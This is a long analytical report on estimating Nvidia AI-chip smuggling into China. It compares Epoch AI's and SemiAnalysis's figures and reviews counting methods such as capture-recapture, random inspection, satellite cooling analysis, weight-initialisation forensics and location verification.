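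A mixture draws each result from one of the two models instead of averaging them. This suits an analyst who thinks one of the models may be wrong but can't tell which. If the true number is 300,000 and the resale model's estimate is too high because it counts many chips twice, averaging it with a sound diversion estimate doesn't remove that error.

The errors in the two estimates are probably partly shared. The detection rate and the sellers' volumes are guessed separately, but both estimates rely on press reports and on similar assumptions about which chips people smuggle. Five cases also appear on both lists, although they contain only about 9,000 H100e. The mixture's range of 190,000 to 1.9 million seems a safer reading of the evidence than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

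The method of combining the two estimates also changes the median. A 60:40 average of 530,000 and 700,000 is 598,000, but the median of the averaged draws is about 660,000. The median is higher because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging lets one extreme draw raise a moderate one. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect. Roughly 60,000 H100e of the headline figure therefore come from how the two estimates were combined, not from evidence of smuggling.

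Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e, but a log-normal approximation of its diversion model gives about a 20% chance that the total is lower, mostly because the Megaspeed chips may never have reached China and detection may be better than expected. The mixture gives about a 16% chance of this.

### Comparison with earlier estimates

CNAS's figure for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 add up to 452,000 H100e, about a third less than Epoch AI's total. Roughly half of the difference arises because Epoch AI estimates that more chips were smuggled, 466,000 rather than 378,000. The rest comes from the types of chip. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, citing their prominence in the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report.

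The three estimates are close given how wide their ranges are, but their agreement is weak support for any of them because ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 figure as its starting point and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures rest on even less evidence than its annual total. For 2024, it divides that total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33% in the last. The rise during the year therefore comes from an assumption that smuggling follows chip supply, not from the known cases.

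### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis derived its figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts, published in November 2026, from its model of where accelerators go after production, not by scaling up known cases. The figure excludes the H20 and H800.

SemiAnalysis didn't say how many chips there were, which generations they were, or what its power figure includes. Tom's Hardware assumed the figure includes only each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for an H200 and 1,000 watts for a B200. Data-centre capacity usually also includes power for the rest of the server and the cooling, which roughly doubles the power needed per chip.

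| If every chip were | Power per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| an H200, chip alone | 700 watts | 2.14 million | 2.1 million |
| a B200, chip alone | 1,000 watts | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| an H200, with server and cooling | 1,400 watts | 1.07 million | 1.1 million |
| a B200, with server and cooling | 2,000 watts | 750,000 | 1.9 million |

Only the H200s with their servers and cooling fall within Epoch AI's interval. But SemiAnalysis's figure covers the period up to autumn 2026, while Epoch AI's ends with 2025. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, another 420,000 H100e would have arrived by mid-November 2026, bringing the total to about 1.1 million. The two estimates would then agree on that row, though Epoch AI notes that the authorities had disrupted several large operations by April. If SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power, its figure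 would be at least double the 1.1 million.

SemiAnalysis also claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion about the scale of smuggling. Officials have given a more modest view in the press. Engadget cites a Bloomberg report that data centres under construction in western China could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips and that US officials think China has already smuggled at least that many.

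### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's public statements on chip smuggling have changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and called it implausible because the systems are so large and heavy. In October 2026 a spokesperson said governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion". On 1 December Huang told two House committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny it, according to The Business Times.

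Two days later he went further at a Senate hearing, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He acknowledged that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the diversion happened several sales down the chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, and that it had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating.

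Whether the diversion is "insignificant" depends partly on which chips count as diverted. The $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors say reached China equals about 0.5% of Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025, and the whole $2.5 billion equals 2.4%. These comparisons are rough because the servers contain parts from other companies and most of the year's sales came before the shipments. A percentage based on court cases also leaves out undetected smuggling, so it would be small even if investigators had found only a tenth of the trade.

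Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. Even if Nvidia loses track of only a small share of its sales, those chips could provide much of the computing power that the export controls were meant to keep out of China.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require buyers outside the United States to run software that identifies where their servers are. If the software works, investigators should catch a larger share of future smuggling, and dividing new cases by the old detection rate would overstate the number of smuggled chips.

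## Would the standard methods for counting hidden populations work here?

Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends on a detection rate borrowed from research on tax evasion and fraud. Statisticians who count hidden groups, such as drug users or trafficking victims, try to estimate that rate from the data instead. Most of their methods would fail for smuggled chips with today's records, but random inspection could work if governments and chip owners cooperated.

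### Two overlapping lists

Biologists count fish by a method called capture-recapture. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, gives the example of a pond from which someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. If a second catch of 100 contains 20 marked fish, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the fish in the pond, so there are about 500:

total = (list A × list B) ÷ overlap

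The overlap also gives a detection rate. The first catch included 20% of the fish in the second, so it probably included about 20% of all the fish.

Purely as an illustration, the same arithmetic can be tried on Epoch AI's case tables. They contain 12 alleged actors on the diversion side and six named ones on the resale side, and five actors appear in both:

12 × 6 ÷ 5 = 14.4 actors

The two tables contain 13 different actors, so the formula implies that investigators have missed only one or two. That can't be right, since the Wall Street Journal alone found more than 70 distributors in 2024.

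The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. But the five actors in both tables are there because the same articles described how they got their chips and how they sold them. Without those five, the resale table has one named seller, Gate of the Era, and the overlap is zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

Matching the cases is also uncertain. Gate of the Era reportedly sold many Supermicro servers, and Epoch AI can't tell whether they came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. If an analyst treated the two as one case, the overlap would rise to six and the estimate would fall to 12, implying that investigators had found every case.

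Large and small actors also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose there are 20 large smugglers, each with a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 200 small ones, each with a 5% chance. Each list would contain about 20 names, and an average of 5.5 names would appear on both, nearly all of them large smugglers. The formula would then give a total of about 73 instead of 220.

Even a correct count of actors would be little help in estimating the number of chips. The actors in the tables range from a student with six chips to the Supermicro case with about 80,000, and an undiscovered actor could be anywhere in that range.

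Researchers could avoid this problem by listing chips by serial number instead of listing smugglers, but they would need large samples. If 466,000 chips were smuggled, Epoch AI's median estimate, two independent samples of 2,000 chips each would have only about nine chips in common. For comparison, C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in Chinese purchase records. Chips also travel together, eight to a server and sometimes thousands to a shipment, so 2,000 chips from ten shipments might be little more informative than ten chips sampled independently.

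### Three or more lists

Multiple systems estimation extends capture-recapture to more lists, which lets analysts allow for some dependence between them. With three lists, an actor can be on A only, on A and B but not C, and so on, which makes seven combinations that researchers can observe. The usual model then estimates the number of actors on no list:

missing = (all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

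If reporters often follow up indictments, for example, the top and bottom of this fraction rise by the same factor, so the effect cancels out. The model still relies on the assumption that the link between any two lists is equally strong for actors on the third list and actors missing from it.

The estimate is unstable when few actors appear on more than one list. Suppose 10 actors appear only on list A, 8 only on B and 6 only on C. Two more appear on A and B only, two on A and C only, one on B and C only, and one on all three. The formula gives 120 missing actors. One more actor on B and C only would cut that to 60.

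The best-known use of the method for this kind of crime is a British government estimate of modern slavery. Police forces, charities, local authorities and other organisations knew of 2,744 potential victims in 2013. Silverman sorted them into five lists and estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000, so the lists covered roughly 20% to 30% of victims. He called the findings tentative because they depended on assumptions that are hard to verify.

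Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the same five lists in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* and showed how much the answer depended on the choice of model. Silverman had started with no links between lists and added them one at a time as long as each improved the fit, ending with six of the ten possible links.

| How the analyst chose the model | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
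|---|---|---|
| Add links between pairs one at a time (Silverman) | 11,313 | 9,918 to 13,046 |
| Include all ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Start with all links between two or three lists, then remove the least useful | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

The first and last intervals don't overlap. Whitehead and colleagues also created 10,000 artificial datasets with a known number of hidden victims and applied Silverman's procedure to them. Its "95%" intervals contained the true number only 39% of the time, because the procedure used the data to choose a model and then calculated the interval as if that model had been known to be correct from the start.

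Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method against its critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested it by treating the people on one list as the whole population and estimating their number from the other lists. In 11 tests using data from three countries, the intervals from a newer version of the stepwise method contained the true number about 90% of the time.

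Those results are encouraging, but they can't show how well the method counts people whom nobody finds, because somebody had already found everyone in the tests. Binette and Steorts note that the data contain no information about the assumption linking the people who were found to those who weren't. They also found that a very slight change in the rule for adding links could widen the British interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. Silverman, in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, later found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers from his original one.

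For chips, the lists might be indictments, press investigations, customs seizures abroad and Nvidia's own site checks. The British data had 221 people on more than one list and still left room for disagreement, while five actors appear in more than one of Epoch AI's tables. Investigators read newspapers, and reporters read indictments. If they follow each other's leads, the lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. If reporters avoid cases that prosecutors have already made public, the estimate will be too high.

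Multiple systems estimation depends on records of who reported each case. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) still recommends it as the cheapest and least biased method for Britain, but the Home Office now merges reports about the same victim into one record. This removes the record of who reported each victim, so nobody can measure how often different sources reported the same person. Agencies that investigate chip smuggling would likewise need to record who found each case independently, and to keep that information after they combine their files.

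### Serial numbers

In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 they estimated 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence suggested 1,550. German records later showed 342. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards, and a random sample of k items has a highest number of m, the estimate is:

total = m + m ÷ k − 1

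The second term adds the average gap between the numbers in the sample, because the true maximum is probably about one gap above the highest number seen.

This method could help estimate Huawei's output, which is in dispute. Suppose researchers found five Ascend 910Cs and the highest serial number was 500,000. The estimate would be about 600,000 chips, with a 95% upper bound of about 910,000. With 20 chips, the upper bound would be only 16% above the highest serial number. Even a single serial number above 200,000 would show that Huawei had made more than 200,000 of the chips.

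The method requires Huawei to number its chips consecutively from a known starting point. If each factory or month had its own series, researchers would need to identify each series and estimate it separately. The sample must also cover the whole production run, since chips that reach the second-hand market may be mostly old ones with low numbers. Huawei could defeat the method at any time by assigning numbers at random.

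Even if Nvidia numbered its chips consecutively, the serial numbers wouldn't show how many had been smuggled. Smuggled and legal chips would share the same series, so the highest number found in China would indicate how many chips Nvidia had made by then. If Nvidia shared its records, though, investigators could use each serial number to identify the chip's first buyer, which could help them trace the smuggling route.

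### Surveys of brokers

Researchers often reach hidden groups by asking members to recruit each other. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) describes the usual design, which starts with 5 to 15 people and gives each of them about three coupons to pass on to others in the group. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give them less weight. For chip sellers, this would give:

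average volume = sum of (each seller's volume ÷ contacts) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ contacts)

If one seller handles 5,000 chips a year and knows 50 other sellers, and another handles 200 and knows five, their simple average is 2,600 chips. Weighting each seller by the inverse of the number of sellers they know lowers the average to about 640. Such a survey could help estimate the volume per seller, one of the most uncertain inputs in Epoch AI's resale model.

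The method is normally used to estimate averages and shares, so it works less well for counting the sellers themselves. *Estimating hidden population size from a single respondent-driven sampling survey* (Yauck, Moodie and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate a group's size from one survey, with a range of possible sizes when the model's assumptions fail.

Chip sellers may be too few for either use. If ten starting contacts each recruited three people, and each recruit did the same, the sample would grow to 40 people after one round and 130 after two. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is only 38 to 150 sellers. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) found that the estimates can be badly biased when the sample includes a large share of the group, and that it takes many rounds to remove the influence of the starting contacts. If sellers were this cooperative, a researcher could try to list all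 of them instead.

Sellers inside China might cooperate, since reselling these chips is legal there and some sellers have already spoken to reporters. But recruiting a competitor is harder than talking to a reporter, and a seller who introduces only friends would bias the sample. Smugglers outside China risk prosecution, so they have much less reason to take part.

A network scale-up survey asks people about their acquaintances instead of themselves:

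size of hidden group = (acquaintances in the hidden group ÷ all acquaintances) × population

*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives an example in which respondents have 100,000 acquaintances in total, 5,000 of whom inject drugs. The estimate is then that 5% of the population injects drugs. This assumes that people form acquaintances at random, know which of their acquaintances inject drugs, and report the numbers accurately.

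Surveying the general public would be an impractical way to count chip sellers. If China had 75 sellers among 1.4 billion people, and each respondent knew 300 people, researchers would need about 62,000 interviews to find one person who knew a seller. They would have to survey people who work in data centres or the server trade, who know far more sellers than the public does. But the assumption that people know each other at random would still fail, and many respondents might not know where a supplier's chips came from.

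Feehan and Salganik offer a version that avoids some of these problems. It divides the total number of reports by the average number of people who would report each member of the hidden group. If everyone in the server trade were asked and they made 3,000 reports of sellers in total, with the average seller appearing in 40, there would be 75 sellers. The method allows for acquaintances who don't realise that someone is a seller, but rumours about innocent firms would still raise the estimate. Researchers would also have to interview a sample of sellers to find the average of 40, so the problem of recruiting them remains.

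### Random inspection

Random inspection starts from chips whose owners are known and checks whether they are still there. It needs a register of chips and their owners, from which an inspector picks serial numbers at random. If a share p of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n checks all find their chip is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible:

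95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an inspector checked 300 chips and found every one, the missing share would probably be below 1%. If a register covered all of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, 1% would be about 200,000 chips.

| Random checks, none missing | Upper bound on share missing | Upper bound on chips missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.9 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200,000 |
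| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 |

In principle, 300 checks could therefore test Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Its median of 466,000 chips is about 2.3% of 20 million. If the median is right, 300 checks should find about seven missing chips, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. They should find about three if the true number is 211,000, the low end of the estimate's 90% interval, and about 16 if it is 1.09 million, the high end.

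Inspectors must pick chips at random from the whole register, because they would learn very little about chips elsewhere by checking 300 in one data centre. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown or an unregistered sale, so inspectors would need to follow up each missing chip before counting it as smuggled.

The idea of sampling chips this way comes from Shavit (2023), who proposed it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* to verify compliance with rules on training large AI models. Governments would track chips from the factory to each owner and keep a directory of owners. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, or have them brought to a neutral site, to check their serial numbers and activity logs and look for signs of tampering. If a chip went missing on the way to its owner, the last holder would be responsible.

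Catching a forbidden training run takes many more checks than estimating the share of missing chips, because a run may use only a small part of the stock. Shavit calculated that an owner with 100,000 H100s would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Catching a run 400 times as large would take only 60. For a worldwide system covering 10 million chips, he estimated about 232,000 inspections a year to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. With 20 million chips and his other assumptions unchanged, the number of inspectors would double.

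Nvidia has since put parts of this idea into practice by visiting customers' sites and developing software that can identify where its servers are. But visits to selected customers are not a random sample of the world's chips, and Nvidia's staff could not tell from their visits to Megaspeed what had happened to the chips they didn't find. A register would also miss any chip that was never entered in it. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the chips already sold, and the stock is far larger now. Including Huawei's chips would require China's cooperation.

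The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip every time they check for one. An owner might copy a serial number onto another machine, or use a long notice period to bring a chip back. If only one check in four exposed a missing chip, the bound would become:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (300 × 0.25) = 4%

That would allow up to 800,000 missing chips out of 20 million, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling. If owners could fool inspectors every time, all 300 checks would succeed even if half the chips were gone. Shavit's safeguards, such as serial numbers burned into the chip and tamper-evident packaging, are meant to make deception harder. Large orders already receive some scrutiny. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but the chips are still on Epoch AI's list, which leaves out diversions known to have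 failed.

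## What can be seen of installed chips from outside?

Researchers who cannot enter a data centre to read the chips' serial numbers have to rely on photographs of the building, machines that respond over the internet, and marks that the hardware leaves in published models.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and large AI data centres need so much cooling that much of the equipment has to stand outdoors. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

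IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The second overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for servers that aren't Nvidia's, so a 500-watt chip would account for 870 watts.

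One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which Epoch AI's model estimates 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Where Epoch AI could only compare its estimates with a less direct figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it tuned the model on these same cases, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Its own analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

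Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

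Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August 2026. The signs included water vapour above a cooling tower, parked cars, and coloured ghost images around the fans, which appear when something moves while the satellite records one colour after another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies the power of the three running buildings by 76%, the reported share of racks occupied across the whole Horinger development area, to get 170 MW. If Huawei's own racks were full, their power would be about 224 MW and their computing capacity about 107,000 H100e, instead of Epoch AI's 81,000.

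The images don't show which chips are inside. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for large AI models, and Cottier and Bye assume that each building was filled with the Ascends that Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gives 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The same 170 MW could run quite different amounts of computing with other chips:

| Chips assumed | Power per chip, with its share of the server | Chips | H100e |
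|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, with some 910Bs | 1,500 watts | 113,000 | 81,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,780 watts | 96,000 | 48,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2,150 watts | 79,000 | 200,000 |

The 950DT row uses Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger, and the Nvidia row uses Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, an American site. Growth in power is also a poor guide to growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the next building to raise the Horinger campus's power by more than 60% in early 2028 but its computing capacity by only 36%, because the 950DT does less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the 910C.

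The 90% interval for the campus runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its 286 MW figure with the capacity of the electrical substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). If 304 MW is the substation's rating, it also has to cover cooling, and with Epoch AI's usual overheads it could support only 217 to 253 MW of computers. That is too little for four full buildings but enough for the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once the fourth opens with 76% of its racks occupied.

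The Horinger campus is only a weak check on the estimates of Huawei's production, because Cottier and Bye took the chip types from Epoch AI's sales figures. They calculate that the campus has used about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. That share is plausible, but the buildings would look the same if Huawei had sold half as many. But the finding fits badly with the US Commerce Department's figure of at most 200,000 Ascends for 2025, since this one campus would have taken the equivalent of more than half of them.

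### The comparison with Colossus 2

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has the most computing capacity of any known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put it at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e in August, about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity with 5.6 times its power. The rest of the difference comes from the chips, because Nvidia's Blackwells deliver about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Huawei's 910Cs.

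Colossus 2 is also a better test of the method than Horinger because SpaceX published chip counts when it filed to sell shares. The filing describes a first cluster of 110,000 chips drawing about 210 MW, a second of 110,000 drawing 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more drawing over 400 MW. Adding 14% to the total for other equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch AI estimated about 850 MW from the cooling, which is 10% less.

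Satellite images had already shown that Elon Musk exaggerated the site's power capacity. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI replied two days later that the site had cooling for only about 350 MW and probably wouldn't reach a gigawatt until May, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил*. Epoch AI later estimated that the site passed a gigawatt, including cooling, between April and June.

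Colossus 2's lead over Horinger may have grown since August. Another Epoch AI page, probably updated later, lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which would make it 18 times the size of Horinger. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that Musk said in September that 550,000 GPUs were working there. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 1.39 million H100e, which falls between Epoch AI's two figures.

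### How much do the lists miss?

Adding up known sites gives a minimum for the world's stock of chips, and so far that minimum has been rather low. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. They found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025, but estimate that these made up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found a larger share of the prominent systems, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

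Satellite work has improved on this. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* reported that 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a sixth. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It calculates this share from its own chip sales estimates, so its list of sites can't confirm those estimates. If Epoch AI has overestimated sales, it has found a larger share of the chips than it thinks.

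In the dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the capacity and China has 15%. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese data as a lower bound. That is reasonable for China's capacity, since the dataset leaves out most systems, but China's share could be too low or too high. If the dataset covered 15% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity, China would have 30% as much capacity as the United States, not the 20% that the dataset implies. If it missed a larger fraction of American capacity than of Chinese capacity, China's share would be too high. Epoch AI's later estimate from customs data puts China's share at 10%.

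Small sites are the easiest to miss because nobody writes about them, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, which may have since received new chips. Some buildings are hard to assess from above. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Permits help in the United States, but many other places don't publish them.

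Smuggled chips would be particularly easy to disperse. A 10 MW hall inside an ordinary data centre could hold about 4,650 Blackwells (nearly 12,000 H100e) at 2,150 watts each. Fewer than 60 such halls could hold all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate. If the chips went into a large campus instead, analysts couldn't distinguish them from Huawei chips in satellite images.

### Chips seen over the network

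Outsiders can occasionally identify installed chips through the software that monitors them. Data centre operators use Nvidia's DCGM Exporter to track the health and performance of their chips, and some leave it open to the internet without a password. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 Nvidia B300s this way in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The B300 is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia may not sell to China.

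Unless somebody faked the readings, this is direct evidence that 32 restricted chips were running on a Chinese state company's network. It doesn't show how China Telecom or its customer got them. Lava also couldn't determine where the chips were, and a telecoms company's network can extend to equipment in other countries.

Estimating a national total from this finding again requires a detection rate, in this case the share of China's B300s that are exposed in this way. China would have 3,200 B300s if one in 100 were exposed, and 320,000 if one in 10,000 were. Nobody knows the share, and 32 chips fill only four standard servers, so one careless administrator could have exposed them all. A researcher could measure the share in a country where the number of B300s is roughly known, but it might not apply to China, where operators have more reason to hide these chips. For the same reason, a scan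 that found none would be weak evidence that China had few.

### What developers disclose about their chips

Developers sometimes name their hardware when they publish a model. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026). Their software searched each model's description, code repository and research paper for the names of chips and related programs, and used a language model to judge the weaker clues. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any hardware for more than 40%.

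Even the positive results are uncertain. The search counts a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence, but a developer may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Omissions also hide politically sensitive choices. The press has widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, yet the company's model descriptions and technical reports don't mention it. The audit counts every model equally, whether it was trained on eight chips or 8,000.

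### Traces in the weights

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a report through his group Unemployment Labs, in which he argued that the chips used to train a model can be identified from its weights. His method uses the random numbers that the weights are set to before training. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed and divides the work among parallel threads on the chip. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has, which is 132 for Nvidia's Hopper generation, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

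Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example of how the number of threads affects where starting values go in the list of weights. With 48 threads, three numbers from one thread go to positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 threads, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of the weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the matches on weights he had held back from the search.

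He reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell layouts. The strongest evidence comes from rerunning the first step on real chips:

- **DeepSeek-V4-Flash:** a B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 selected rows of weights exactly, and an H100 reproduced none of them.
- **DeepSeek-V3, an older model:** an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and the B300 failed, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports.
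- **Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI:** a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that DePue tested.

The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue found one other explanation, an AMD MI300X with about half its processing units switched off. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from small differences in the numbers and considers it very unlikely for the other five. The MI300X is also barred from export to China.

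By 14 November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code lacked data for two of the six models. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he hasn't named them. No detailed rebuttal has appeared, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reported no comment from the four companies.

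DePue's public claims are stronger than those in his report. He announced on X "conclusive forensic evidence" that the companies had built their newest models on Blackwells, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). His report says the match "supports, without proving, the inference" that Blackwells also did the training. A developer could set the starting values on one machine and train on thousands of others. The weights also don't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia, which was legal at the time.

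For older models, the method can't even show whether the chip was restricted. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* notes that the H100, H200 and H800 all leave the same trace, and Nvidia once sold the H800 to China legally.

The report also estimates that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These numbers don't come from the traces. They come from a separate calculation:

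chips = arithmetic needed for training ÷ (speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × training time)

A model's weights show its size but not how long or how efficiently it was trained, and often not how much data was used. DePue's group assumes that the largest runs took two to three months. A run that needs 3,000 chips for three months would need 4,500 for two months. The group says it isn't confident in its chip counts. Even if the counts are right, 12,000 Blackwells equal about 30,000 H100e, which is less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Some or all of those Blackwells may also have been abroad.

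Developers can also avoid leaving such traces in future, for example by generating the starting values on an ordinary processor. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* proposes a related method that might then help with models that customers reach over the internet. It would identify the type of chip from a model's answers alone but, like DePue's method, would not show how many chips there are.

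### Chips that prove where they are

Location verification would give investigators a record of where each chip is. In the usual proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

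maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

Each millisecond between a server's message and a chip's reply allows for at most 100 kilometres between them. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, because a slow connection could delay the reply from a chip that is still in Malaysia. Smugglers could relay the messages through another computer, but that would only add to the delay. The method can't distinguish between places as close together as Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

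Nvidia had not yet released its location tool when Tom's Hardware reported Lava's finding. The company later announced a plan to make foreign buyers run such software. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would go further by making verification a condition of export. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that controlled chips have a location mechanism before export. Exporters would also have to report any chips they learned had been diverted or tampered with.

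If every new chip responded regularly, Nvidia or the government could count chips by country without visiting any buildings. But the only sign of a missing chip would be that it stopped responding, and chips also stop responding when they are in storage or on a network without internet access. If 2% of 5 million enrolled chips stopped responding, up to 100,000 could have been diverted, but the true number might be close to zero. The unresponsive chips would need the same follow-up as chips missing from a random inspection, and a copied secret key could hide a diverted chip just as a copied serial number could.

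Such a count would show where a rented chip is but not who uses it, and it would leave out Huawei's chips. It would also miss most of the Nvidia chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install the software.

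## Can the total be worked out from use, including chips rented abroad?

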